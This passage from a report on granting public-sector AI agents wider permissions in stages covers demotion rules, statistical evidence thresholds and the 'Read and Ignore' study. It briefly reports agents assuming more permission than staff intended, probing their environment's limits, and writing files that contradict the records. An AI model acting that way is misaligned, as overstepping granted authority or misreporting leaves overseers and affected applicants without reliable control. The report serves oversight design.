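The government advice above to start small sets no number of successful cases that an office needs before taking the next step, and the World Economic Forum leaves the thresholds for its "promotion gates" to each deployment. Research frameworks are more specific. *HAIF* (2026), which covers teams of people and AI systems, recommends a minimum number of work cycles before each promotion. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) treats each skill separately, so an agent with wide permission to summarise may have no permission to send anything.

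| Framework | What earns wider permission | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| *HAIF* | 3, 5 and then 8 cycles at successive tiers, an error rate below the tier's threshold, no critical errors, and enough people to check the work | One critical error, two cycles in a row above the threshold, or too few people to check |
| *The Digital Apprentice* | Evidence of competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorisation | A fall in quality, without waiting for a person |
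| World Economic Forum | Evidence that meets thresholds set for the deployment | Review dates and triggers set for the deployment |

Both research frameworks make promotion slow and demotion fast. This is reasonable because an undeserved promotion may lead to an association losing its hall, which is worse than the staff time wasted by an undeserved demotion. Under *HAIF*, any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval, so a junior officer who notices something odd doesn't have to find a manager first.

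The rule about two bad cycles also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a cycle has 100 cases. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would exceed the threshold by chance in about 9% of cycles, but would exceed it in both of two given consecutive cycles less than 1% of the time. An agent whose error rate has risen to 3% would fail both about 65% of the time. The rule therefore rarely penalizes a good agent but can be somewhat slow to catch a bad one, which is why the separate rule on critical errors matters.

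When an institution demotes an agent, the demotion has to cover everything the agent has started, including work it has passed to others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes cancelling the active credentials along the whole chain when the agent's reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. Otherwise, a helper might keep sending letters after the grants agent that gave it the work has been suspended.

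Small teams may find all this too much. In the *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, an Urban Institute guide for American state and local agencies, Cressman (2026) accepts that not every project can meet every goal. Cressman advises builders in that position to put the agent's main risks first, record what they cannot do and why, and plan to close the gaps as the agent matures. The playbook's governance section covers review paths together with types of change. Matching the review to the change is useful for an office with three technical staff, since correcting a letter template shouldn't need the same review as giving an agent access to payments.

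### What 300 clean cases prove

The number of cases that someone checked matters much more than the number of cycles, because a cycle could contain ten cases or ten thousand.

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent. The chance of no serious errors in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An office that has seen *n* cases without a serious error can calculate how high *p* could be before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

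For 300 cases the bound is 1%, because an agent that fails in 1% of cases would get through 300 without an error only about one time in twenty. The table applies the formula to the fund with 20,000 applications a year.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong letters a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

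The true error rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But after 400 unchanged letters, the officer still cannot rule out 150 wrong letters a year, and an office that had completed three *HAIF* cycles of ten cases each could not rule out 2,000.

The fund receives about 90 applications per working day, and five reviewers can read that many in full. They would need a little over three days to check 300 cases and about seven weeks to check 3,000. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as many cases. Establishing a rate of one in 100,000 this way, which might be appropriate for an action that could kill someone, would take about 15 years. For such actions, an institution has to rely on limits that hold even if the agent fails.

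The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, then 300 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate, and the office needs 500 to get back to 1%. If the officer confirmed the 400 letters without reading them, those confirmations are no evidence of the agent's accuracy. Planted errors measure the catch rate, so they are part of the evidence for promoting an agent as well as a check on its reviewers.

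An office must also set the rules of the test in advance. If it tests 20 agents that each fail in 1% of cases, about one will probably complete 300 cases without an error by luck, and the office might then promote that one. Restarting the count after every error until a clean run appears can also lead the office to promote an agent that was only lucky. A single error doesn't have to end the trial if the office has planned for that possibility. With one error in *n* cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the office can continue to roughly 475 cases and still support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

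### When the record no longer applies

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will resemble the ones already checked and that the same system will handle them. An office cannot rely on either assumption for long.

A low average error rate can hide a higher rate among difficult cases. If 5% of applications contain handwritten letters, a random sample of 300 includes about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 shows only that the error rate for such applications is probably below about 18%, so the agent could be mishandling one in eight undetected. A fund that cares about the villages that send these letters would check a larger share of handwritten files than of other files. A sample of 300 is also weaker evidence if the applications all come from one week, one region or one consultant, because the cases are not independent.

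Offices often add harder cases because the first stage went well. For example, an office might start with complete applications for small sums, see no errors, and then add disputed applications for large sums. The earlier record is rather weak evidence that the model will handle the disputed applications well, even though it is good evidence for the kind it has already processed.

Giving an agent a new tool can make its existing mistakes more serious and allow new ones. If the agent only drafts letters, an officer will usually correct a wrong address. Once it can send them, the same mistake discloses a villager's finances to a stranger. The agent can also make new mistakes, such as sending a letter twice, and three thousand good drafts provide no evidence about how often it will do so.

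A model update is the most awkward change, because the supplier may make it without asking the institution. The new version has no track record, and although it will often resemble the old one, only testing can show how closely. *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, tells institutions to treat models, data, tools and agents as controlled technology assets and to manage changes to them accordingly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence for it deteriorates or no longer applies. New evidence could restore that authority, up to a ceiling that people have set.

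An office can recover much of the evidence with little work if it has kept its test cases. It would run the new version on the same 3,000 files and compare the outcomes, amounts and addresses, ignoring differences in wording. If 8% of the results changed, reviewers would have 240 files to read, which would take less than three days. The comparison would not reveal mistakes that both versions make, but reviewers have already looked for those.

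### Agents that have to find their own work

As an agent's permission widens, its instructions need less detail. A manager who once asked for a summary of application 614 may eventually write "see where we stand with the hall grants". Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested what agents do with instructions this open-ended in *Read and Ignore*.

The researchers built four public-service scenarios: a participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each was a set of files that an expert in the field had checked for plausibility. The files contained problems the team had the authority to fix, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data, and the researchers knew the correct solution to each. Ten models ran each scenario 15 times under each of four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps. Three prompts set no task (one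 was "Do what you want."), and the fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory.

| | Prompts without a task | Explicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the scenario's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs in which it produced a file or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

With no task, the agents mostly read and then did nothing. In 80.3% of these runs they wrote no file before their steps or time ran out, often because they kept rereading the same material. Only 9.3% ended with a file whose checkable content was all correct, and 1.4% ended with one that contradicted the records. With an explicit task, half the runs included no look at the records they were meant to summarise. (The prompt was loose enough that an agent might have thought a list of file names would do.)

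Another 600 runs used the more natural instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The nine models that were also in the main test named at least one of the problems in 59% of runs and worked on one in 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older version, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, but it wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%, so it needed the most checking of any agent in this part of the study.

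These results complicate a rule that promotes an agent for making few errors. An agent makes no false statements in cases it leaves untouched, so it could get a perfect score on 300 cases after skipping 240 of them. The office has to count unfinished work as a failure, or at least require a minimum amount of finished work. The researchers' own university had to weigh errors against output when it selected a model to advise on admissions. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models in the study, because none of its files contradicted the records or consisted of empty filler. That may be right for admissions advice, where a wrong answer could lose someone a place. A flood relief office might prefer a model that finishes more work, even if it makes more errors.

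The study also supports testing on an institution's own records. Kozachek and Srivastava compared the scenarios with 1,000 earlier runs by the same models in a nearly empty workspace. The models ranked similarly in both settings by how often they produced something (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order), but their rankings by how often they read the records were barely related (0.19). The agents tested the limits of their environment 60% less often when it contained real material, so an agent that behaves well when it has plenty of material may behave less well when it has little.

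Some of these findings may already be out of date, because the ten models were small or fairly old by November 2026 and current agents are probably much better at finding something to do. The files never changed during a run, whereas real offices have deadlines and colleagues who reply. The agents also couldn't ask questions. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, which would often be the correct response in an office. Agents can also assume too much permission. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving them wider permission than staff intended.

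### Probation and spending limits

Institutions have long extended trust to people in stages. A new grants officer might need a colleague's countersignature for six months, then approve awards of up to £5,000 alone, and eventually up to £50,000. The World Economic Forum compares introducing an agent to onboarding a new employee, but says the similarity is only structural, because agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or concern for their reputation.

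Spending limits designed for human officers also work fairly well for agents, because a limit caps the harm from one decision whether or not the decision-maker is reliable. Agents also need a limit on total spending. An officer who may approve £5,000 at a time will handle perhaps ten such awards a day, while an agent could approve a thousand in a morning, for a total of £5 million.

The limit can also depend on how sure the agent is. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every act, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for agents. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must pass the matter on or do nothing outside it. In one version, an action falls inside if the probability that it meets all the requirements exceeds a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. An office might require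 95% for adding a tag and 99.9% for making a payment. But someone has to check whether the probabilities are right, and it takes about 3,000 actions without a failure to confirm that those rated at 99.9% fail no more than once in a thousand.

Probation transfers less well to agents. After six good months, a manager knows something about an officer's character as well as their skill, and the officer will be the same person in the seventh month, but a supplier may have replaced an agent's model by then. People's abilities also tend to go together in familiar ways. An officer who can assess a disputed budget can almost certainly copy an address correctly, but an agent's success at the harder task is weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

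A good new employee also asks when a case is beyond them, and managers may rely on this more than they realise. Samson and colleagues found that, in Amsterdam's tests, models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at flagging questions they could not answer. The city's advisers had said they could accept a model that fails to answer, provided it is honest about its limits. An office that widens an agent's permissions based on accuracy alone could therefore choose one that rarely asks for help. It could test for this by including some files that nobody could decide without more information.

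*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that organisations can trust insiders with substantial authority because that authority sits within a wider system of institutional controls, which automation changes. A colleague at the next desk may notice that the new officer has refused four village halls in a row, but an agent has no colleague beside it. Its mistakes may also spread further, because an institution can have many agents built on the same model.

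An office can test an agent on 3,000 old files, far more than a recruit would tolerate, before assigning it a live one, and can repeat the test after every change. It can also reduce an agent's permissions without holding a hearing or upsetting an employee. These are good reasons to test agents much more rigorously than new staff.

### The case for moving faster

Waiting for evidence also prolongs existing problems. While an office collects 3,000 clean cases, people still make mistakes, applicants wait, and Japanese officials finish parliamentary answers after one in the morning.

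A strict threshold can also reject an improvement. Suppose grants officers wrongly refuse or approve 3% of applications and an agent would get 2% wrong. The agent has about a 0.2% chance of deciding 300 cases without an error, so a rule requiring a clean record would almost certainly exclude it. For every 3,000 applications that officers then decide instead of the agent, about 30 more associations receive a wrong decision. It would be fairer to compare the agent with the officers on the same files, giving serious errors more weight, and to promote the agent if it did clearly better. The usual obstacle is that the office has never measured how often its officers are wrong.

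An institution that starts cautiously may never move past the first stage, even if no one decides to stop there. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) warns that governments which invest in the wrong places risk undermining confidence in the technology and launching pilots that fail to scale. A first stage limited to trivial tasks makes this more likely, because it produces little benefit to report and little evidence about more important tasks. Staff who are tired of waiting may also use their own tools, as judges in Québec did, and that use produces no evidence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026) sets out governing questions for each stage of a project. An office could add a date by which someone must widen an agent's permission, narrow it or shut the pilot down.

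The reply to this argument is that moving too fast does harm that is harder to reverse. If officers make 30 scattered mistakes, the fund can correct them on appeal. But if it has let its experienced officers go and the agent then fails, nobody is left to take the work back. *HAIF* accounts for part of this problem by making a shortage of people to check the work a ground for demotion. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger while the old arrangement still exists alongside the new one, and for tasks whose results staff can undo.

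The fund could avoid some of the delay by running a shadow test, in which the agent processes live applications and records what it would have done, while officers decide as usual without seeing its answers. The test could include difficult files from the first day, because the agent's answers have no effect. If the agent and the officers disagreed on 5% of 3,000 applications, 150 files would need a third person's judgment, and five reviewers could read them in less than two days. The fund would learn the officers' error rate as well as the agent's, except for mistakes that both make. It would not learn how the agent handles replies from applicants, so an officer would still need to confirm the agent's first letters to them.
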